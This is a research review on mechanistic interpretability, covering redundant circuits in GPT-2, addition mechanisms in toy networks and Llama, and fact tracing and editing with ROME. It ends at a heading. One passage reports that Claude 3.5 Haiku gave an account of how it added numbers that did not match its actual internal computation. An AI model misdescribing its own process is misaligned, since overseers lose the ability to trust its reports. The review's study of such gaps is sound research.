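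One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every subgraph of a network by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The gates had to be consistent with each other and with the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations.

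The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested two of them. They searched for ways to assign groups of neurons to each algorithm's intermediate gates with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and found 159, including some for each algorithm.

An invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

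h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(2(x1 + x2) − 1), y = 3h1 − 2h2

| Number of inputs equal to 1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If h1 counts as 1 whenever it is above zero and h2 counts as 1 only when it reaches 3, then h1 is an OR gate, h2 is an AND gate, and the output is "h1 and not h2", which is XOR. But one can also treat h1 as the AND gate, by counting it as 1 only when it reaches 2, and h2 as the OR gate. The output is then "h2 and not h1", which is also XOR.

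An interchange intervention distinguishes these two interpretations. Copying h1 = 0 from a run with no 1s into a run with a single 1 gives y = −2, which counts as 0. The first interpretation predicts this, while the second predicts 1. Interventions can therefore exclude interpretations that are consistent with ordinary runs, but more than one may still remain. In the trained network, all 159 assignments passed this kind of test.

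The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the experiments don't settle whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

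Some of the 85 circuits may be others with useless connections added, because a circuit didn't have to be minimal to be counted. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A researcher who only wants to know the algorithm can ignore this difference. But the two XOR algorithms both passed, even though they differ in what the network computes along the way.

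### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, which finds a circuit by learning a mask that turns each edge on or off. Each edge e has a number l_e, which gradient descent adjusts while the model's weights stay fixed. The value σ(l_e), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping that edge. The search favours masks that keep few edges, provided the model solves the task when every other edge carries zero and fails it when the kept edges are removed instead.

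After finding one circuit, R, Chen and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over every edge e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole model.

On the indirect object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of grammar and coding prompts, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 5% to 11%.

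The circuits overlap more than these figures suggest. Of the components that appear in either circuit, 64% appear in both, so the circuits differ mainly in how their components are connected. Without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges. When Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times, all the circuits shared 11 edges, and the model got over 90% of prompts right using only those edges.

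Three of those 11 edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model still got 86.7% of prompts right. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none of them is indispensable. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is hard to explain because removing one already breaks the chain.

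Searches that avoided all three edges failed on the full task, but succeeded when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names. They take this as evidence that even the three-edge core is not essential. But splitting the prompts also makes the task much easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can then succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

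Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why multiple circuits exist. They assume that each edge adds a fixed vector to the logits on the test prompts, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. If the space of possible sums is divided into cells of width δ and there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, and their logits differ by at most δ. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, both circuits output it. A stricter version of the count guarantees that two such circuits have little overlap.

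Every extra prompt weakens the guarantee, because it multiplies the number of cells. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, which allows at most 2^156 circuits. If two logits matter on each prompt, the proof's bound on the number of cells reaches at least 2^156 with 78 prompts. Beyond that, counting alone can't show that two circuits coincide. They may still coincide, because an edge tends to have similar effects on similar prompts. The assumption that effects simply add up is also doubtful when the search sets 96% of the edges to zero.

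### Finding a solution or building one

A search over 32,491 edges may find the route the model uses, or it may assemble a new one from the model's parts. Zero ablation makes the second possibility more likely because it puts components in conditions that never occur in normal operation.

The three-edge chain looks like an example. Wang and colleagues classed head 7 in layer 10 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the full model it attends mostly to Mary, so it works against the right answer. The chain keeps only the edge that supplies what the head copies and drops the edges that determine where it attends, which should make it attend equally to every position. The head would then lower John's logit more than Mary's, because John appears twice and Mary once, and Mary would end up with the higher logit. If this is right, the chain solves the task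 by using the head in a way that the full model doesn't.

Chen and colleagues argue instead that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. One of their own results counts against the circuits being independent. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the second one works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

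The search also set a low bar for success, accepting any circuit that gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Because Chen and colleagues had excluded every prompt that the full model got wrong, this test could not distinguish a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour from one that merely solves the task. Their results with another method, Edge Pruning, suggest how much the criterion matters. The lowest edge overlap between two circuits was 6% when the loss scored only the task, but 34% when it required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

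Even a conventional search, without learned masks or zero ablation, can give different circuits for reasons unrelated to the model. ACDC removes edges one at a time and examines the heads within each layer in an arbitrary order. When Chen and colleagues varied that order, using activations from other prompts as replacements, 608 edges appeared in at least one circuit but only 174 appeared in all of them.

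### Controls on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues used untrained models to show that a flexible translation can produce a match by itself. Researchers can apply the same control to other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

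*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. Some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. A result well above chance is a harder problem if a random network gives nearly the same result. The paper therefore proposes repeating the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only one block, or use a partly trained checkpoint, depending on which alternative explanation they want to exclude.

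The paper's own experiments cover correlations and probes. For circuits, it cites Méloux and colleagues, whose exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations in random toy networks.

For Chen and colleagues' experiment, the control would be to learn masks for a GPT-2 with random weights. If some mask got nearly every prompt right, the 100% scores would be weak evidence of what GPT-2 had learned. If none did, the scores must depend on something that training produced, but the model might still not normally use the circuit that the search found. The three-edge chain would probably fail in a random network, because it needs a head whose weights suppress names. Even if it did, the chain might still use that head abnormally in the trained model.

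*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, the evidence or the criteria are too weak to single one out. In overdetermination, the network really contains several routes that are each sufficient. Researchers need to accept a narrower class of explanations if the criteria are weak, and to use more targeted interventions if the redundancy is real. Chen and colleagues attribute their circuits to redundancy, but the three-edge chain and the effect of changing the loss suggest that weak criteria explain at least part of the result.

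### Different edges, same computation

Circuits can also differ in their edges without differing in what they compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of words such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers made one dataset from each of four word-frequency bands and a fifth that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times on each dataset in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

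The circuits varied a lot. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits from the same band of data. But a circuit found on one sample did almost equally well on another from the same band, with accuracy 99–102% of the original. Edges found only in one band's circuits gave 81–97% as much benefit on the other bands as on their own.

The circuits also had a common core. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five datasets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges common to all five recovered only 14% in the largest model, so keeping only those would have missed much of the mechanism. They did include most of the previous token heads and induction heads known to perform this kind of copying. Previous token heads attend to the preceding token, and induction heads use the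 previous token heads' output to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that in six of the models, copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLPs. In these models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms differ as much as these two.

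One piece of their evidence is less convincing. They moved activations between prompts from different frequency bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This result is for the layer with the strongest effect, which was at or near the end of the model. By then the activation at the last position may already contain the answer, in which case moving it would change the output even if the model had computed the two answers differently.

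Bayat Makou and colleagues also review work on larger changes. They report that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models and across sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithms stayed stable while the components changed. Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared the indirect object task with one about the colours of objects in GPT-2 Medium, and found that the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. However, Merullo and colleagues extracted only one circuit for each task, and it is hard to judge whether 78% is high without knowing how much two circuits for the *same* task would overlap.

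Other results count against concluding that the algorithm is always the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two examples. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that different sentence templates for the indirect object task led to systematically different circuits, and that the same head could carry different signals while keeping its broad role. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different computations.

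### Which claims survive

These 1,158 edges are still enough to choose the right name when all other edges are set to zero, even if a second set can do the same. But this shows only what the edges can do under that ablation, not whether the full model uses them in the same way.

A claim about the algorithm can still hold if different circuits all implement it. To check this, researchers need to find several circuits, using different prompts and random starting points, and test each one for the algorithm. Equal accuracy doesn't show that two circuits use the same algorithm. Wang and colleagues' circuit uses the position of the repeated name, while the three-edge chain probably just counts names. Replacing the position signal with one from another prompt should change the first circuit's answer, but the chain has no component that receives this signal.

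Claims about which route the model takes need the most additional evidence. Such claims are still meaningful when many subgraphs are sufficient, because on any one run every component adds a definite vector to the residual stream. Researchers can measure these contributions while the rest of the model runs normally, and check whether the components in a proposed circuit have the same activations when the circuit runs alone as they do in the full model. If two routes contribute, the right claim is that the model uses both, with an estimate of how much each contributes.

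The claim that a head "belongs to the addition circuit" also has to change. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes many edges that the search found by chance, but an edge can appear in every run because the method is biased towards it. All 20 of Chen and colleagues' penalised circuits for the indirect object task shared 11 edges, including the three that probably solve the task by counting names.

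## Attributing addition to a circuit

Researchers first reverse engineered a complete addition algorithm in networks trained only on modular addition. Those who later studied language models borrowed much from this work, especially the idea that a network can store a number as a position on a circle.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly, but got the other pairs right only after around 10,000 passes over the training data.

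The algorithm they attribute to the trained network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then takes three steps:

1. It turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. It finds the point for a + b, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos w(a+b−c), which is largest when c is the right remainder.

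On a single circle, the candidates next to the right answer score almost as well as the right answer. The network therefore uses five values of k and adds the five scores, which all peak together only at the right answer.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. The matrix that leads from the MLP's neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each value of k. Along those directions, the formulas for the sine and cosine of w(a+b) explain 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity, so the intermediate results of step 2 are present where the algorithm uses them. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues ablated the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they ablated all the others.

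Replacing the network's logits with the formula from step 3, which explains 95% of their variance, reduced the error on test pairs. This is good evidence that the formula captures what makes the network's answers correct, but it also means the formula is slightly more accurate at addition than the network.

### Another route to the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, whose weights don't depend on the input. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The network with ordinary attention then added angles as described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers' points.

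A clock face shows how this works. The numbers 8 and 6 lie at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is the position of 2. This is correct because 8 + 6 = 14, which is 2 on a 12-hour clock.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 10 and 12. Nearly opposite numbers give a midpoint close to the centre and therefore a weak signal. In the formula for the logits, this appears as an extra factor:

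Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

The logit for the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence only in the network with constant attention. When they restricted that network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Different pairs of numbers lie opposite each other on each circle, so one circle can compensate where another fails.

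With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in this network's logits. The Clock formula describes the wrong algorithm but still explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a good approximation. The two algorithms were distinguished by testing a prediction on which they disagree.

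At a coarser level, the two networks work the same way, putting numbers on circles and favouring the answer at the combined angle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for all such networks, but reports that the number of frequencies varies greatly with the architecture.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for similar mechanisms in a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it sums of two numbers up to 100 and questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with equivalents for weekdays and hours. They conclude that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than starting at August and moving six places round a circle of months. The circular method was a natural guess because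 earlier research had found that language models represent the months as a circle in calendar order.

On their account, the model represents a number on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at an angle of n × 360°/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit numbers written in base 10. To add 6 and 8, the model has to add their angles on each circle:

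| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Combined angle | Position on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |
| 50 | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The circle with period 100 could in principle identify any number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. Circles with shorter periods separate them better. If a candidate's score on each circle is the cosine of its angle from the combined position, as in the small networks, and all six circles count equally, then 14 scores 6 in total and 15 scores about 3.1. Without the circle of period 2, the scores are 5 and 4.1, so the model could more easily confuse the two numbers.

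By the same calculation, 114 also scores 6. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

### Moving a sum into a question about months

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two numbers. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position in the prompt, they found eight directions for the starting month and eight for the number of months to add. In 93% of tests, patching the first set from another prompt changed the answer as if the starting month had changed. Patching the second set had the same effect for the number of months to add in 98% of tests. Just after this MLP, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they found directions for the answer with 85% accuracy. Results for weekdays and hours were similar.

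This supports the claim that the two inputs come together in layer 18's MLP. The evidence is less complete for ordinary sums, where the search found the answer with 97% accuracy but could patch either operand separately only 62–64% of the time.

To find out which operation takes place there, Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks. When they moved the answer's directions from "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to output "February", whatever the prompt asked. Across such patches, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answers normal months questions correctly. Patching the other way, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, tended to produce 14 and never produced a month. Sometimes it produced 114, as one would expect if the model relied on the six circles alone.

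These results support the claims that the directions hold a sum and that the model uses the same kind of number in both tasks. They are also less likely to be a product of the search, because Feucht and colleagues ran it on each task separately and so did not select for directions that work across tasks.

Weekdays fit less neatly. The patches made sense only if Monday counted as 5, a numbering that Feucht and colleagues inferred from the results. In a later experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. The two numberings may be compatible, since Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and 10 shares a position with 0 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

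### The month circle and the wrong answers

The model represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't seem to use that circle to add. If it did, "two months after January" and "fourteen months after January" would lead to the same point, March. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from such pairs into sums, the model output different numbers, 3 and 15 in this example.

Two other findings support this. Probes detected the month circle at the starting month's word, but not reliably at the last position until layers 22–25, well after the sum had appeared. This is weak evidence by itself, because the probes covered only the five main directions of variation. The model also answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the answer wrapped past December, which should be no harder than any other step on a circle.

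So researchers can infer the wrong algorithm even when a probe finds a clear structure that matches the task perfectly. The model may use the month circle later, when it converts the sum into a month, but Feucht and colleagues didn't study that step.

Patching also helps to locate the model's mistakes. For example, the model gets the month wrong for "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. Feucht and colleagues report that patching from months questions the model had answered wrongly still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The caption of the matching plot, which counts answers that are 100 too high as correct, gives a similar figure of over 60% for months questions in general, so it is unclear whether the 63% is a separate result for the wrong answers. Either way, it is a share of interventions, and researchers can patch one question into many different sums.

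If the figure holds for wrong answers, the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the result. Saying that it can't add months would then fairly describe its behaviour but misdescribe the circuit.

### Steering the circles

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer by training probes to find them in ordinary sums, then using the probes to steer the model's answers to the calendar questions. For "four months after March", whose sum is 7, they moved the activation to the positions for 6 and checked whether the model answered "June" instead of "July". On average, the target month became much more likely.

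However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. The effect also varied between prompts. It was strong for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but a signal that large might overpower others that normally matter. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company that led the research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

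Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the model to place the starting month and the number of months more exactly on their circles, without training it on any answers. Accuracy on months questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, a slightly larger gain than from ordinary training on the answers. But when they patched only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy was 37.3%. The training had also changed something else the model needed, perhaps the conversion from sums to months.

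### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that produce the sum. They scored each neuron in layer 18's MLP by how far its output lies along the directions for the answer, and kept the 28 that scored above a threshold chosen by eye, about 0.2% of the layer's total. They then tested the model with these neurons set to zero, and again with all the other neurons in that MLP set to zero instead.

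| Task | Normal model | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Months, adding 13–24 | 64.9% | 70.8% | 23.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The fall from 95% to 24% shows that the model depends on these neurons to add. The 86% shows that the model needs little else from this MLP, but it does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves, because every other layer was running normally. The 24% is also far above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute.

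Feucht and colleagues also found that each neuron responds periodically to the sum, with one of the six periods, and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons that share a period add up to an arrow that points roughly to the position of 22 on their circle. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. Multiplying them could plausibly produce the products of sines and cosines needed to add angles. For ordinary sums, though, both readings depend on both numbers, so the explanation is less clear.

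One test targeted a more specific role, that of two of the neurons in the circle of period 2, one responding to odd sums and the other to even ones. Setting only these two to zero made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers, such as 15 instead of 14. This is better evidence for the stated role than a general fall in accuracy, since the role predicts which wrong answers become more likely.

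The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. With only these neurons active, most of the additional errors came from sums of large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded neurons with longer periods. The six circles also can't distinguish 14 from 114, yet the model usually gets sums up to 200 right, so it must use something else to make that distinction. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and don't claim that others add this way.

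### Adding with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or simple memorisation. Many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, others respond to different features, such as an even first number, and together they favour 158.

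"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer were enough for high faithfulness. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If a circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer the highest logit, 20, it gets 0.95 before normalisation, even though its answer is wrong. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right.

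To identify the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with lists of prompts that fit a given pattern. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they labelled the neuron with that pattern. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation. They then ablated all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. This supports the claim that these neurons matter for the inputs their labels describe.

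The heuristics explained the model's errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail on prompts that too few heuristics covered, but the prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons than the prompts it got right. Those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less when the model failed.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons for a sum written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. In three Llama models, they found a shared set of neurons in the later layers. Keeping only these neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the performance, provided the set was large enough. Removing them reduced performance much more than removing random neurons.

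Naganna and colleagues also took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They infer that the formats share a circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model fails. But both runs involve the same two numbers, and these neurons are in the layers that write out the answer. Copying their activations may therefore supply the finished answer, whatever went wrong earlier.

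Neurons shared across formats also don't necessarily do the same thing in each one. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, although the heuristic labels overlapped considerably for many of the rest.

### Parallel paths in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

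One could call these two paths heuristics, since neither gives the answer alone. They also resemble the circles in Llama, where period 10 gives the last digit and longer periods give the rough size. The resemblance doesn't show that the two models share a mechanism, because the researchers studied them with different methods.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. A model's description of its method is another output, so it can't replace evidence about the circuit.

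### One mechanism at two levels

"The model adds on circles" and "the model uses a bag of heuristics" could both be true of the same neurons. A neuron that writes to the circle of period 10 might respond most when the sum ends in 2, and Nikankin and colleagues' method would label it a heuristic for results that end in 2. A neuron with a long period might respond to a broad range of sums, and the method would label it a range heuristic. An orderly system of circles could therefore look like a bag of heuristics to someone who classified its neurons one at a time.

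The labels Naganna and colleagues report for addition in Llama-3-8B fit this reading. The most common types concern the digits of the result, its remainder after division, and the range it falls in. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use circular features for addition, but consider them only part of the mechanism because they also found many other patterns.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number do so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. When the networks were analysed with the frequencies natural for addition, they seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messy algorithm. With the frequencies suited to multiplication, only a few were active. Neurons that seem to implement an assortment of rules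 may therefore be implementing one rule that the researcher's categories can't express. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristics by patterns that people can recognise.

The two accounts still differ on whether neurons have to work together. If the heuristics are independent, each can raise the right answers on its own. On the circle account, neurons with the same period have to work together, because only their combined output points in the right direction. The arrows for 18 + 4 suggest that they do, as does the use of the same neurons for months and numbers. But this evidence concerns 28 neurons in a single layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues examined thousands across 16 layers. Layer 18 may add on circles, with later layers using many separate heuristics to turn the result into a number or a month. To test this, researchers could patch a single circle from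 one sum into another and check whether the later neurons respond as its new position predicts.

The accounts also differ on whether the model has a robust algorithm, and part of that disagreement is about which numbers the claim covers. Feucht and colleagues tested numbers up to 100, where the model is right about 95% of the time. Their results support the claim that Llama adds numbers up to 100 on circles, with some errors. They don't support an unrestricted claim that it adds, and they don't rule out a function like quus, which departs from addition at larger numbers.

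Within the tested domain, the best level of description depends on the prediction. Saying that the model adds is enough to predict its answers to most sums. Predicting that a patch meant to produce 14 will sometimes produce 114 requires describing the circles. Predicting which ordinary sums the model will get wrong may require describing individual neurons, although so far they have explained those errors only slightly.

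## Attributing fact lookup to a circuit

Success on new cases is some of the best evidence that a network runs an algorithm. Researchers can test whether a circuit adds, for example, by giving it sums that nobody has tried, because the rules of arithmetic determine the right answers. They can't test fact lookup this way, because no rule leads from "Space Needle" to Seattle, and a model that never encountered this fact in training cannot work it out. If the model answers correctly about an unfamiliar subject, it has probably guessed from a clue, such as an Italian-sounding name.

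Attributing fact lookup to a circuit requires evidence of where the answer first appears in the network and how it gets there. In a lookup, a component receives a representation of the subject and outputs information that the prompt doesn't contain, so the information must come from the component's weights. Other components may carry this information to the end of the prompt, select part of it, or raise the logits of every plausible answer. Ablating any of these components can damage the answer, so ablation alone can't identify the lookup.

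### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls such facts. They ran GPT-2 XL normally on a prompt, then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually spoiled the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some activations from the normal run. The effect of those activations is

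P(right answer, noise with restoration) − P(right answer, noise only)

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that, at this token, MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

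Tracing measures what activations carry, and a layer's activations can carry information that an earlier layer supplied. To test whether the MLPs' weights hold the facts, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite them, using a method they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations for a subject form a key, k, and the matrix returns a value, Wk. To make the key k\* return a new value v\*, ROME replaces W with

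W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so keys for which this product is near zero keep their old values. ROME finds v\* by searching for a vector that makes the model output the new object.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and 96.4% of the time when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, roughly where they had measured the largest effects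 by tracing. They took this agreement as evidence of where and how the model stores facts.

### Whether the best place to edit is where the fact is

That agreement was between averages, but if tracing locates individual facts, a fact it places in layer 6 should also be easier to edit there than one it places elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact and each of several layers, they compared the tracing effect with how much ROME raised the probability of a false object, as a share of the largest possible rise.

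The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. They also tried three other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely copies the set-up of causal tracing.

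On Hase and colleagues' reading, tracing finds where activations carry a fact, while editing finds where a change to the weights can override it. They prefer this to the conclusion that tracing fails to locate stored facts. For example, if layers 5 to 8 together add 6 to the logit for Seattle, an edit to layer 15 that adds 10 to the logit for Paris changes the answer, even if layer 15 held nothing about the Space Needle before the edit.

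This second reading fits the results without assuming that tracing is wrong, but it weakens the original argument about where facts are stored. If edits succeed in layers that didn't hold the fact, a successful edit shows only that an MLP can hold a fact, not that it held the original one. Tracing is then the only support for the storage claim, and it measures activations rather than weights.

### Knowledge neurons

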